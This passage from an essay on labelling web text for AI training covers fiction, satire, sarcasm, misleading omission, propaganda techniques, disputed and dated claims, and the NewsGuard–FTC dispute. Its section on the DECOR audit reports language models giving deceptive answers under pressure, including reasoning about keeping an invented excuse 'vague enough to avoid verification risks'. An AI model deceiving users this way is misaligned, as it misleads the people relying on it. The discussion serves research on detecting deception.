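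Missing headings should not matter much for a long piece of fan fiction, because Piper and Zhou's classifier relied on the words in the story. A short extract would be harder to classify, especially if it contained no invented names or places.

Invented first-person stories on forums can be mislabeled even in the training data. Piper and Zhou used 2,643 Reddit stories as examples of non-fiction because they came from forums for true stories, with prompts such as "What is your scariest real life story?" Any invented answers would have been labeled non-fiction too. An invented story is a lie if the writer wanted readers to believe it, but the same words would be fiction on a forum where everyone knows the stories are invented and plays along.

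Alternate history is also difficult because it can read like a textbook. Piper and Zhou tested something close to it by having GPT-4 write 100 made-up stories full of historical dates, with social groups instead of individual characters and no descriptions of bodies. A classifier trained on pages from recent books recognised none of them as fiction, while one trained on folk tales and non-fiction books recognised 99.5%.

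Piper and Zhou conclude that such stories are easy to detect with the right training data. That may be true of GPT-4's stories, which resembled folk tales in other ways, but a human author's imitation of a history book might not be so easy to detect. The test also contained no non-fiction, so it can't show how many real histories the second classifier would have labeled as fiction. A language-model judge could detect that the events never happened, but that wouldn't distinguish the story from a lie about history.

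The hardest cases are fiction written in the form of factual documents. The SCP Foundation is a collaborative horror project whose writers describe imaginary objects and creatures in the style of dry research files. Its site has a prominent disclaimer that the entries are fiction. Dupré's *Google's AI Overviews Feature Is Telling Users That SCP Horror Fiction Entities Are Real* (2026) reports at least 20 cases in which the AI-written summaries in Google's search results presented these entries as fact. One summary described a dead man's head that crawls along the seabed like a crab, and said that DNA and dental records had identified him. The Next Web's *Google's AI is confidently telling people that horror fan-fiction monsters are real* (2026) adds that when another outlet repeated the searches, some summaries called the creatures fictional.

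A filter given only an entry's text might not receive the disclaimer. Classifiers that rely on wording would probably do badly too, because SCP writers deliberately avoid the style of a novel.

Hoaxes are even harder to tell from deception. In 2017 a blogger called Neuroskeptic wrote a paper about an invented disease, "Kyloren Syndrome", to expose flaws in scientific publishing. The Decoder reported that Google's summaries later presented the disease as real. A hoax like this works only if someone believes it at first. The paper was arguably deceptive when Neuroskeptic wrote it and became a joke once the blogger revealed the hoax, but that explanation may be on a different page.

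### Satire and fake news

Satire looks like fake news on purpose, so researchers have built collections that contain both. *WISE* (Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury, 2025) describes a collection by Golbeck and colleagues of 283 fake and 203 satirical articles about politics. Classifiers typically labeled 75% to 83% of these articles correctly, while calling every article fake would be right 58% of the time.

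Chhetri and colleagues took titles from a much larger collection of Reddit posts. They used 10,000 from posts labeled as satire and 10,000 from posts labeled as misleading or manipulated content, which they treated as fake news. The best of ten small models was 87.6% accurate, which is good for titles averaging 83 characters.

But it may not carry over to other sources. If satirical and misleading posts came from different Reddit communities, a model could learn each community's habits, much as classifiers learned to recognise Reuters in the ISOT news corpus. *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (Gupta, Liu and Joshi, 2026) reports that text-only classifiers trained on the Golbeck articles took similar shortcuts, learning the style of the articles rather than the content of the jokes.

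Gupta and colleagues tested whether language models understand satire, using 500 articles from The Onion, an American satirical site, and 500 from the Betoota Advocate, an Australian one. Each model had to name the real event, person or habit that an article mocked and explain how the satire worked. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the answers from 1 to 5.

| Models | Naming the target | Explaining the satire |
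|---|---|---|
| Four small open models, both sites | 1.7–2.3 | 1.9–3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, 100 Betoota articles | 4.1–4.5 | 4.9–5.0 |

About half of the small models' answers got the lowest score for the target, often because they repeated the article's invented people and events as if they were real. The prompt labeled the article as satire, so these models might do even worse on an unmarked page. The GPT-5.6 models rarely had this problem. Three human annotators also scored a sample of the small models' answers, and their scores generally correlated with Gemini's but were higher.

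Small models explained satire better when the prompt broke the task into steps: what the narrator says, what the author means, and how the difference creates the satire. Llama 3.1 8B's score for explaining Betoota articles rose from 2.8 to 3.6. A developer could use similar steps for labeling, since satire differs from deception in whether the author wants readers to believe what the page says.

### When a copy loses its source

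The publisher's name is often the best clue to satire, and copying can remove it. In 2024, soon after Google launched AI summaries in the United States, its summary for the question "How many rocks should I eat?" included advice to eat at least one small rock a day. PC Gamer reported that the advice came from an article in The Onion. According to Google's account of the incident, *AI Overviews*, hardly any web pages discuss the question seriously, and a geological software company had republished the satirical article on its site. Google then limited the use of satire and humour in its summaries.

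This case shows how a satire label can fail. NewsGuard's label would cover The Onion but not the software company, whose site might well look like a good source on rocks. If a pipeline removed duplicates and happened to keep the company's copy, the corpus would contain the article without the most useful clue that it was satire. The case doesn't show that a model had learned the advice in pretraining, because the summary came from a search result.

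Developers could reduce this problem by passing the satire label between copies of an article before removing duplicates. If any copy comes from a known satire site, every copy can get the label. This would add little work, because the pipeline has to find the copies anyway.

A labeler could still miss a joke that another outlet has rewritten as news. In 2020 the Welsh journalist Ben Black published an April Fools' story claiming that the town of Cwmbran held a world record for roundabouts. Black added a note the next day to explain that it was a joke, but a larger publication had run the story as news and refused to take it down, according to TechSpot. Google's AI summary was presenting the claim as fact five years later.

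### What the writer meant and what readers see

Sarcasm often has no publisher or genre to identify it, so it matters most who labels it. Writers know whether they were being sarcastic, but readers have to guess, and they may miss sarcasm or see it where there is none.

Some writers mark their own sarcasm, for example with a hashtag or the "/s" that many Reddit users put at the end of a comment. Researchers can collect these labels in large numbers, but they are noisy because plenty of sarcastic people don't add a mark. Researchers can also ask writers to label their own posts. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) describes iSarcasmEval, for which people labeled their posts in English and Arabic and rewrote the sarcastic ones to say what they meant. These labels are more reliable, but there are far fewer of them.

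Even an accurate sarcasm label is of limited use if the text gives no sign of sarcasm. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) includes a sarcasm test drawn from a Reddit collection with 64,666 test examples, many of which only make sense with an image or article that the original post linked to. To find examples that could stand alone, the researchers kept those that had at least 100 characters and a reply, which left 679, or about 1%. Models have to classify three examples at a time. If all three must be right, guessing would succeed about 12.5% of the time, and a model that classified 80% of individual examples correctly would succeed only about 51% of the time.

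Labels from readers measure whether sarcasm is recognisable. Suppose 100 comments are sarcastic and readers recognise 60 of them. A classifier trained on the readers' labels would learn to treat the other 40 as sincere. One trained on the writers' labels would have the correct label for all 100, but the text of those 40 might contain nothing that marks them as sarcastic. The writers' labels are the better target for labeling a corpus, and the readers' labels give a rough idea of how close a labeler can get to it.

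Language models disagree about sarcasm too, and the same model can change its answer when the prompt changes. *Seeing Sarcasm Through Different Eyes* (2025) found this when it compared 12 models on 2,409 posts that combined text with images. Unless the prompt suggested otherwise, the models tended to take posts literally. A labeler that did this would mistake a joke about silver drops for a false medical claim. Google's summaries made the same mistake with forum posts, for example by recommending glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Newer models may do better, as GPT-5.6 did on satire.

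### Discarding literature or keeping invention

A labeler that can't reliably recognise invented text will either remove some literature as false or leave some invented facts unmarked. There is only limited evidence on how much harm each mistake does.

De la Rosa and colleagues measured the effect of fiction most directly, by continuing to train a 7-billion-parameter Norwegian model on different sets of books. Fiction lowered the model's average benchmark score by 1.4%, while non-fiction raised it by 3.2%. But fiction also made the model's writing more varied, and the benchmarks didn't test creative writing or understanding of plots. Roland and So compared versions of BERT, an older language model, trained with and without about 7,000 novels, and concluded that novels particularly affected how the model generated characters. A developer who removed fiction might see little change in test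 scores but end up with a model that writes less well about people.

Leaving invented text unmarked also has a drawback. In *FictionalQA* (2025), models trained on documents about invented events got better at multiple-choice questions about those events, while a model trained only on ordinary web text did not. The questions were about the invented world, so this doesn't show that the models would present the events as real. *Phare* (2025) includes a more direct test of whether a model repeats satire as fact. The model gets a serious question that has a satirical answer on record, such as what the second most common cause of death in the United States is (the satirical answer is "yoga").

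Whether it is worse to discard fiction and satire or to keep them probably depends on the kind of text. A novel gives a model hundreds of pages of evidence that it is a novel, and its false claims usually concern people who don't exist, so discarding it seems worse than keeping it. Keeping seems the worse mistake for an invented research file, or a satirical article that has lost its source. Such a page looks factual, and if few other pages discuss its subject, little in the corpus would correct it. These pages are also a small part of literature, so removing some by mistake would do less damage.

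### A "not asserted" label

A labeler with only the labels "deceptive" and "not deceptive" has no good label for fiction. "Deceptive" is wrong, but "not deceptive" puts a story in the same class as a medical textbook. A third label, "not asserted", would cover text whose author does not present its claims as true.

The extra label helps even if the classifier doesn't improve. Suppose a judge finds false claims on 1,000 pages, 700 of them fiction or satire and 300 deceptive. A classifier then sorts the pages and puts 12% of them in the wrong group, about the error rate in the Reddit test.

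| Pages | Deceptive or not | With "not asserted" |
|---|---|---|
| 616 invented pages, recognised | Kept with no warning | Kept and marked as invention |
| 84 invented pages, mistaken for deception | Removed | Removed |
| 264 deceptive pages, recognised | Removed | Removed |
| 36 deceptive pages, mistaken for invention | Kept with no warning | Kept and marked as invention |

Both systems remove the same 348 pages, but the system with the third label also adds a warning to the remaining 652 not to take their claims as fact. The warning gives the wrong reason for the 36 deceptive pages among them, but it is still better than no warning.

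Checking first whether the author means a page as fact could also save money, because a page plainly not meant as fact needs no search for evidence about its claims. The risk is that a labeler would mark true stories as invented. The example with 8% precision shows that these errors could be numerous, so a developer might apply the label only when there is strong evidence that a story is invented.

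Some pages need a fourth label, "unclear". When models in the sarcasm study had a neutral option, they used it often, which suggests that forcing a choice hides a lot of uncertainty. The comment about the furious doctor should be labeled "unclear" unless the thread makes its meaning clear. It shouldn't be labeled "not asserted", because that is a definite claim about the writer.

One label per page is also too coarse for some fiction. A historical novel can give the correct date of a battle on the same page as an imaginary conversation, and labeling the whole page as fiction would cast doubt on the date too. A developer who wants to keep the date as a fact would have to label individual claims, as with quotations.

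Dishonest sellers could exploit the label too. The silver-drop seller might add "for entertainment only" at the bottom of the product page, hoping a filter would treat the page as fiction. A labeler that searched for such phrases would have trouble distinguishing the seller's disclaimer from the SCP Foundation's. The rest of the page is better evidence, because a seller who asks for payment needs customers to believe that the drops work.

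## How can persuasion that misleads without a false statement be labelled?

The silver-drop seller has a better way past a falsehood filter than a disclaimer: a product page on which every sentence is true.

| Sentence on the page | What the page leaves out |
|---|---|
| Doctors have used silver for centuries. | They used it mainly on wounds and infections. |
| Hospitals still put silver dressings on burns. | Patients don't swallow the dressings. |
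| The silver in our drops is 99.99% pure. | Swallowing silver can turn the skin permanently grey. |
| Maria has diabetes and takes our drops every morning. Her blood sugar is now normal. | She started taking insulin in the same month. |

Many readers would conclude that the drops treat diabetes, although no sentence makes that claim. *AVCORP* (2026) lists this tactic as strategic omission, arranging a true account so that the missing facts lead readers to a false conclusion. If the seller wanted readers to reach that conclusion, the page is deceptive text.

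### Honest and misleading persuasion

Honest writers also choose which facts to include. An op-ed in favor of a sugar tax is advocacy. It argues openly for one side, and readers expect it to spend little time on the other. In advertising, an honest shop can praise its bandages without mentioning that a rival's are cheaper. Propaganda is more organized. *Unmasking Propaganda* (Creanga, Lihor and Dinu, 2026) describes it as a systematic and deliberate effort to manipulate public opinion, partly by highlighting some facts and playing down, omitting or inventing others.

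An advocate or advertiser misleads by omission if a missing fact would change readers' conclusions. Omission alone is weak evidence of deception, because every text leaves something out. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) identifies eight types of omission in news, and one of them, simplifying a complex issue, was more common in real news than in misinformation.

### Information manipulation theory

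The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people in conversation expect one another to say enough, tell the truth, stay relevant and be clear. He called these expectations the maxims of quantity, quality, relation and manner. According to *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), the information manipulation theory that communication researcher Steven McCornack proposed in 1992 explains deceptive messages as covert violations of these maxims.

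The silver page violates quantity by leaving out Maria's insulin, and relation by bringing up burns, which are irrelevant to diabetes. It doesn't violate quality, the only maxim that a falsehood detector checks. To count as deception, the violations also have to be covert. A seller who wrote "we have never tested the drops on people with diabetes" would be open about giving readers little evidence.

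Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *DECOR*, built an automatic audit from this theory and applied it to answers by language models. One AI agent splits the background facts that the model had into small units and gives each a weight *w* from 1 (peripheral) to 3 (decisive). A second agent scores how far the answer manipulates each fact under each of the four maxims, using 0, 0.33, 0.66 or 1. The average of those four scores is *m*, and the whole answer gets:

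deception index = sum of (*w* × *m*) / sum of *w*

Suppose an auditor of the silver page knew three facts:

| Fact | *w* | Scores above 0 | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria takes insulin | 3 | Quantity 1 | 0.25 |
| No trial shows that the drops treat diabetes | 3 | Quantity 1, relation 0.66 | 0.415 |
| The drops contain silver | 2 | None | 0 |

The index is (0.75 + 1.245 + 0) / 8, or about 0.25 out of 1. That is low for such a misleading page. Completely hiding a decisive fact violates only one maxim, so it raises *m* only to 0.25. Cai and colleagues found that averaging the four scores generally worked better than taking the highest, because manipulative text from models tends to violate several maxims. A web page that misleads through a single omission might need a different rule.

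In a test on 600 answers to scenarios that pressured a model to deceive, DECOR with GPT-4o as the auditor ranked a deceptive answer above an honest one 93.5% of the time, compared with 89.9% when GPT-4o judged directly whether the answer was deceptive. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the auditor, DECOR's figure rose to 97.4%. On 47 longer conversations, the GPT-4o version's figure was only 65.4%.

### How well people agree about deceptive answers

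Two experts had labeled the 600 answers independently, using three categories from the related interpersonal deception theory: falsification (inventing facts), concealment (omitting important ones) and equivocation (being vague to hide a problem). They also labeled the reasoning the model had written before each answer.

| Domain | Kappa for answers | Kappa for reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 0.933 | 0.865 |
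| Healthcare | 0.913 | 0.889 |
| Social interaction | 0.877 | 0.964 |
| Entertainment | 0.868 | 0.882 |
| Education | 0.554 | 0.680 |
| All domains | 0.836 | 0.870 |

Cai and colleagues attribute the low figure for education to the difficulty of telling strategic vagueness from simplification for teaching. The same difficulty will probably affect web labeling, because much of the text that developers most want to keep is simplified explanation.

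Agreement on web pages would probably be lower in every domain, because a web page comes without a record of its author's reasoning or a scenario that lists the hidden facts. In one scenario, a publicist has to invent a health excuse for a celebrity, and the model writes in its reasoning that the excuse must be "vague enough to avoid verification risks". Anyone who reads that can tell that the answer is deceptive. DECOR also needs the list of hidden facts, so it could not audit the silver page until someone had discovered Maria's insulin.

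Even when DECOR has the facts, it can miss deception that uses only true statements. In one case, a salesperson admitted that a product was not made for sensitive skin but still steered a customer with sensitive skin towards it. DECOR missed the deception and scored the answer zero on every fact.

### Why checking each claim misses omission

A system that splits the silver page into claims and searches for evidence on each would find nothing to refute, because the claims mislead only when read together.

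Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, measured this weakness. They took 1,303 accurate summaries of books and television episodes, split each into events, and had a language model retell the events in a different order. In one story, Mike is violent, he and Amy break up, and she later goes out with John. In the reordered version, Mike seems to become violent because Amy went out with John.

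FactScore, a method that checks small claims one by one, ranked an accurate summary above a reordered one 50% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4o mini, the model that FactScore used, did so 64% of the time when it judged each text as a whole. Newer models may do better, but both methods had the original story for comparison, which a web labeler would not.

To notice an omission, a labeler has to work out what readers will conclude and then find a fact that undermines that conclusion. Tang, Wang and Tung (2025) added these steps to existing fact-checking systems in *The Missing Parts*. One of their examples is the true claim "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher".

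1. The system sorts the evidence into facts that the claim presents and facts that it leaves out.
2. It infers the implied conclusion, here that Obama's policies caused the increase.
3. It lists assumptions behind that conclusion, such as that bills had risen more slowly before, and asks whether the conclusion would survive if each were false.
4. It looks for omitted facts that bear on the important assumptions. Electricity prices had risen faster under the previous president, so the system changes its verdict from true to half-true.

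With these steps, one system's recall for half-true claims rose from 38% to 67%, while its precision stayed at about 55%. But the evidence came from PolitiFact's own articles, so a journalist had already found the missing facts. Only 93 of the 2,000 test claims were rated fully true, so the test is a poor measure of how often the system would wrongly flag honest writing.

### Where a labeler could find the missing fact

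Sometimes the fact missing from a headline is in the article below it, so a labeler could compare the two without searching for other sources. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) examines news previews that mislead by omission and attributes 67% of the misleading cases to missing background or conditions.

A fact that one page omits may appear on other pages. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes a system that compares a news article with related coverage and writes what the article leaves out. This suits events that many outlets report, but few sites are likely to have covered a small shop's silver drops.

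A third option is to write down the implied claim and check it like any other. "Silver drops treat diabetes" is easy to search for, and a published fact-check may already cover it. The labeler would not need to know about Maria's insulin, which is probably not public. At the search prices used earlier, checking one implied claim per page would cost about one cent a page, or roughly $100 million for the Olmo 3 web pool.

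According to *RCMN* (2026), models can often infer from a claim and its context how readers will interpret it and what its author wants, but they are much less reliable at identifying how the claim misleads, especially when it does so by omission. The paper recommends using such easily obtained signals to decide where to look for evidence.

The labeler may infer implications that aren't there. DECOR flagged one honest answer partly because of the phrase "focus on personal well-being", which it treated as a false hint that someone was ill. Some implied conclusions, such as "our economic policies are working", are also politically disputed.

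### Detecting propaganda techniques

Much persuasion research looks for particular techniques instead of missing facts. In *Holistic Inter-Annotator Agreement and Corpus Coherence Estimation*, Stefanovitch and Piskorski (2023) describe a project in which about 40 annotators marked 23 techniques in about 1,600 news articles in six languages.

| Group | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Attacks on reputation | Name-calling, guilt by association, casting doubt, accusing someone of hypocrisy, questioning someone's reputation |
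| Justification | Appeals to group pride (flag-waving), authority, popularity, values, and fear or prejudice |
| Distraction | Misrepresenting an opponent's argument (straw man), changing the subject (red herring), answering criticism with a counter-accusation (whataboutism) |
| Simplification | Naming a single cause, offering a false choice, predicting an unlikely chain of consequences |
| Calls | Slogans, phrases that shut down discussion, claims that the time to act has come |
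| Manipulative wording | Emotionally loaded language, deliberate vagueness, exaggeration or minimisation, repetition |

Agreement between annotators was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.342 before experienced curators resolved the differences. Alpha between the two curators was 0.588. When two annotators had marked almost the same words, they disagreed about loaded language only 4% of the time, but about red herrings and whataboutism 50% of the time. Annotators can recognise loaded language from the wording alone, but to recognise a red herring they have to decide what is relevant.

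Automatic detectors also do worse as the task becomes more detailed. The scores below come from different datasets and use different versions of F1, so only large gaps between them are informative.

| Task | System | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an article is propaganda | Trained classifiers | 0.98 |
| Decide whether a sentence contains any technique | Small model trained for the task | 0.74 |
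| The same | Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 0.67 |
| The same | GPT-5, prompted | 0.66 |
| List the techniques in an article, out of 14 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.64 |
| Find each passage and name its technique | Small model trained for the task | 0.26 |

The article-level score that Creanga and colleagues cite from earlier work is very high, but a classifier might reach it partly by recognising publishers, as happened with the ISOT news corpus. In their own test, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 78% of the techniques present, but only 54% of those it listed were correct. Its F1 was 0.94 for loaded language and 0.18 for appeals to popularity.

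*ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) reports the sentence and passage scores, which are for English. A model with 7 billion parameters and no training for this task scored 0.68 on sentences, slightly above GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This suggests that scores depend less on a model's general ability than on learning how the annotators applied the labels. Stronger models have appeared since, but they would be scored against the same inconsistent labels.

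A technique detector would be poor at finding misleading text even if it labelled every technique correctly. The 23 techniques don't include leaving out an important fact, and under the guidelines annotators were not to use outside knowledge or confuse the task with fact-checking. On the silver page, an annotator might mark only the sentence about hospitals, as an appeal to authority.

### Keeping legitimate argument

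A filter that removed persuasive text would also remove much legitimate argument. Op-eds use loaded language, legal briefs appeal to authority, and "Smoking kills" is both a slogan and an appeal to fear. Stefanovitch and Piskorski illustrate one persuasion technique, the claim that the time to act has come, with a passage from Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech. Kmainasi and colleagues warn that people could use detectors of persuasive text to suppress legitimate criticism, satire or political expression.

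Propaganda detectors can mistake ordinary articles for propaganda. In *When Agents Persuade* (2026), researchers had language models write articles with and without propaganda. A detector caught 99% of GPT-4o's and Mistral 3's propaganda and 77% of Llama 3.1's, but it also flagged 14.4% of Llama's ordinary articles and 24.5% of Mistral's. The ordinary Llama articles it flagged averaged 2.6 rhetorical techniques, compared with 2.2 in those it didn't flag.

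A developer can avoid much of this damage by grading persuasion under a separate label, similar to how propella-1 grades commercial bias. The grades below are illustrative and run from 0 (none) to 3 (strong).

| Text | Persuasion | Misleading by omission? |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entry on silver | 0 | No |
| The rewritten silver-drop page | 1 | Yes |
| Honest shop's page about bandages | 2 | No |
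| Op-ed for a sugar tax, with fair use of evidence | 2 | No |
| "Smoking kills" poster | 3 | No |
| King's speech | 3 | No |

A filter that removed everything graded 2 or above would delete the speech and keep the silver page. With two labels, the developer can keep strong arguments and act only on text with a misleading omission. The label for misleading omissions should include the implied claim and the missing fact, so that an auditor can check both.

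Annotators would still disagree about grades, but confusing a 2 with a 3 does little harm if neither grade leads to deletion. The grade is also useful for honest text. A judge normally reads the legal briefs from both sides, but a web crawl may contain only one. A high persuasion grade would at least show that the document argues for one side.

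## How should claims be labelled when people disagree or the facts change?

Any truth label, including one for a misleading omission, depends on someone establishing the facts first. Sometimes nobody has, or the facts have changed since the author wrote the page. The right label depends on why there is no simple verdict.

| Reason | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Experts disagree | "Raising the minimum wage reduces employment." | Disputed among experts |
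| Evidence is missing | "Our family has sold silver drops since 1987." | Unverified |
| The dispute is about values or definitions | "The national debt is too high." | Value judgment |
| The answer has changed | "Angela Merkel is the chancellor of Germany", on a page from 2019 | True when written, out of date now |

More research might settle the question about wages, and an old invoice could show when the family started selling drops. Evidence alone can't show that a debt is too high, because people disagree about how much debt is acceptable. The claim about Merkel only needs a date. A single label such as "contested" would hide these differences.

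Some sentences belong in two rows. "The minimum wage is too high because it eliminates jobs" combines a value judgment with a disputed factual claim, so a labeler would have to split it.

A claim should be labelled contested only if informed people disagree about it. Many web pages may say that silver drops cure diabetes, but the claim should still be labelled false, because informed people agree that it is.

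### How often fact-checkers agree

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, compared more than 22,000 articles from January 2016 to August 2022 by PolitiFact and Snopes, another American fact-checking organisation. A program that compared wording found 749 Snopes claims that PolitiFact also seemed to have checked. The two organisations gave 521 of them (69.6%) the same rating. The researchers then read the other 228 cases to find out why the ratings differed.

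| Reason for the difference | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes has extra ratings, such as "scam" and "miscaptioned" | 98 |
| The organisations focused on different parts of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes found too little evidence, while PolitiFact reached a verdict | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the two organisations agree almost completely, with one real contradiction in 749 claims. That count overstates the agreement for anyone who wants to use the verdicts as labels. Setting aside the 57 mismatched claims and the 98 differences in rating scales makes sense, but the organisations then gave the same rating to only 521 of the remaining 594 claims, or 88%.

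The other 73 differences would affect a label. For example, both organisations found that members of the US Congress had not given themselves a 21% pay rise. Snopes rated the claim "false", but PolitiFact chose "mostly false" because the budget for lawmakers' offices had gone up. The one contradiction was over the word "anyone". The politician Ben Carson had written that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship, and the organisations disagreed about whether that meant only immigrants.

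Fact-checkers may agree less often on harder claims. Lee and colleagues report that Lim found PolitiFact and *The Washington Post* agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but less often on statements in between. Marietta and colleagues also compared fact-checkers and found that they agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the national debt.

Whole articles are also harder to label. The Patriot Post's *Studies Show Professional Fact Checking Is Subjective* (2024), a column on a conservative opinion site, cites research by Allen and colleagues in which three fact-checkers rated 207 articles. All three agreed on only 49.3% of the articles, with a kappa of 0.38. The column treats this as evidence that fact-checking is subjective. The fact-checkers may have disagreed partly because anyone rating an article has to decide which of its claims matter most, as labelers of web pages also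 must.

### Keeping the disagreement in the data

Researchers usually settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote, which discards information about how many disagreed. If six of ten annotators call a page misleading, a majority vote gives it the same label as if all ten had, while a soft label of 0.6 records the split.

The two labels teach a classifier different things. Let *p* be the probability it gives that the page is misleading. Training on the soft label minimises

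−(0.6 ln *p* + 0.4 ln(1 − *p*)),

which is lowest when *p* is 0.6. Training on the majority label minimises −ln *p*, which keeps falling as *p* approaches 1. The classifier therefore learns to be certain about a page that divided the annotators.

ChaosNLI, a dataset that Nie, Zhou and Bansal released in 2020, has 100 annotators' answers for each of 4,645 examples. In most of the examples, annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. The best models of the time were nearly perfect on examples where people agreed but barely better than guessing where people were most divided, a difference that an average score would have hidden.

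In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2022), Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran trained a model to predict each annotator's answers separately. On seven tasks involving hate speech and emotions, it matched or beat models trained on majority votes. Its uncertainty also followed the annotators' disagreement more closely.

These methods predict what people will say, which is useful for sarcasm or offensiveness but can mislead on questions of fact. If 40% of annotators believed that silver drops cure diabetes, 0.4 would accurately record their opinions but would be a poor estimate of the probability that the drops work. For factual claims, a split vote is more useful as a sign that a specialist should look at the page.

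### Labels with a date

For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren linked ulcers to a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*. Many specialists were sceptical at first, but by the mid-1990s doctors widely accepted that infection causes many ulcers. A web corpus can contain digitised text from before and after this change.

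| Text | Correct when written? | Accepted by experts when written? | Correct in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 textbook: "Infection plays no part in stomach ulcers." | No | Yes | No |
| 1985 article: "Bacteria cause many stomach ulcers." | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2019 news report: "Angela Merkel is the chancellor of Germany." | Yes | Yes | No |

If a language-model judge in 2026 were asked only whether each claim is true, it would probably mark both the textbook and the news report false. It would be right about the textbook, since infection caused ulcers in 1975 too, but that error is no reason to think the author was careless or dishonest. It would be wrong about the news report. Searching for evidence could make such mistakes more likely, because a search for Germany's chancellor will mostly return pages about the current one.

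Mistakes from ignoring dates add up when a labeler combines claims to label a page or a source. Suppose a newspaper's archive has 1,000 accurate articles from 2019, and 200 of them describe someone as holding an office they have since left. A labeler that ignores dates and marks a page false if any claim is refuted could flag all 200. If the developer then used those labels to rate the newspaper, the newspaper's score would fall because it kept its archive online.

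A dated label records when the author made the claim and when someone judged it. The textbook's label might read "Accepted in 1975; false, as judged in December 2026." The second date matters because verdicts can change quickly. Lee and colleagues cite a claim that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Snopes rated it "unproven" on 9 April 2021, and PolitiFact rated it "false" three days later. Snopes also has an "outdated" rating, which avoids calling a once-correct claim false.

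A judge can use evidence from any period to decide whether a claim was correct when written, as long as the evidence is about the right date. To decide whether experts accepted the claim at the time, the judge should use only sources from then. Telling a model to judge as if it were 1975 may not be enough, because it has learned what happened later.

Finding a page's date can also be difficult. The crawl date gives only the latest possible date of writing, so a page crawled in 2020 might date from 1998. If a page has no reliable date, "correctness depends on date" is a better label for the claim about Merkel than "false".

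### Four ways to settle a dispute

Expert consensus is the obvious standard for medicine and science, where professional bodies and review articles summarise the evidence, but it can be wrong for years. A labeler that followed it in 1985 would have marked the article about bacteria and ulcers false, and a developer who removed pages marked false would have deleted the correct answer. Dating the label makes such a mistake easier to find later but doesn't prevent it.

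Editors of the English Wikipedia maintain a public list of sources whose reliability they have repeatedly discussed. The verdicts range from "generally reliable" to "deprecated", which means that editors should generally avoid the source. Editors can rate parts of one site differently. For example, they rate articles by *Forbes* staff as generally reliable, but not those by the magazine's outside contributors. Anyone can read the discussions behind a verdict. However, the verdict depends on which volunteers take part, and nobody chooses them to represent experts or the public.

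Another option is to require agreement between people who usually disagree, as Community Notes does. This guards against one-sided verdicts, but it lets either side block a label even when the facts are well established, and both sides can agree on something false.

A labeler can also give a probability instead of a verdict. Its probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, about 70 out of every 100 claims that it rates 0.7 turn out to be true. This can only be checked on claims whose answers are known, which excludes disputed claims. Good calibration on settled questions therefore doesn't show that a 0.7 for the minimum-wage claim is right. The claim that the national debt is "too high" has no correct probability.

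Expert consensus still seems the best default for labelling scientific claims, with a date on each label and a separate label for claims still in dispute. Probabilities suit predictions and claims that new evidence will soon settle. Wikipedia's list and votes across camps are more useful for choosing sources and reviewing labels than for deciding what is true. Whichever method a developer chooses, someone has to decide who counts as an expert or a reliable source, and in the United States that decision has become a political and legal fight.

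### The dispute over rating companies

In May 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, ordered NewsGuard to hand over documents about its ratings, methods and customers. The FTC was investigating whether advertisers and agencies had illegally agreed to keep advertising away from certain publishers. NewsGuard sells its ratings to both advertisers and AI developers. It had rated the website of Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster, 20 out of 100.

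The FTC alleged in April 2026 that large advertising agencies, which are supposed to compete, had colluded by agreeing on common standards for avoiding "misinformation". Regulators said this had cut the income of many conservative publishers, according to the State AG Report. FTC chairman Ferguson wrote in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* that NewsGuard was one of 17 organisations with outstanding demands. He argued that the demand did not punish NewsGuard for its opinions, because other recipients had not published similar ratings. A Newsmax spokesman told WTOP News, in *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026), that NewsGuard's purpose was to deprive conservative media of advertising.

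NewsGuard (2026) sued in February, arguing that its ratings are protected speech and that the government has no legitimate role in correcting what it considers bias in private opinions. It also objects to the FTC's conditions for a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic, which effectively barred the merged company from using its ratings, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. In a separate case over a similar demand to the liberal group Media Matters, a federal court found that the FTC had acted out of "retaliatory animus", as Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Drops NewsGuard Probe After Yearlong Dispute* (2026) reports.

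The FTC withdrew its demand to NewsGuard on 17 April 2026, saying that settlements with three other agency groups had resolved the issues behind the demand, according to MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard*. Those settlements bar the agencies from considering publishers' political views when they buy advertising, unless a client tells them to. The FTC later announced a similar order with Havas, the last of the six largest agencies. NewsGuard is still challenging the Omnicom condition, and an appeals court heard arguments on 6 October, as Perlman (2026) reports in *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

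Both central claims could be true. Competitors might break the law by agreeing to use a rating even if the rating is fair and its publisher has the right to publish it. The court case therefore may not settle whether NewsGuard is biased.

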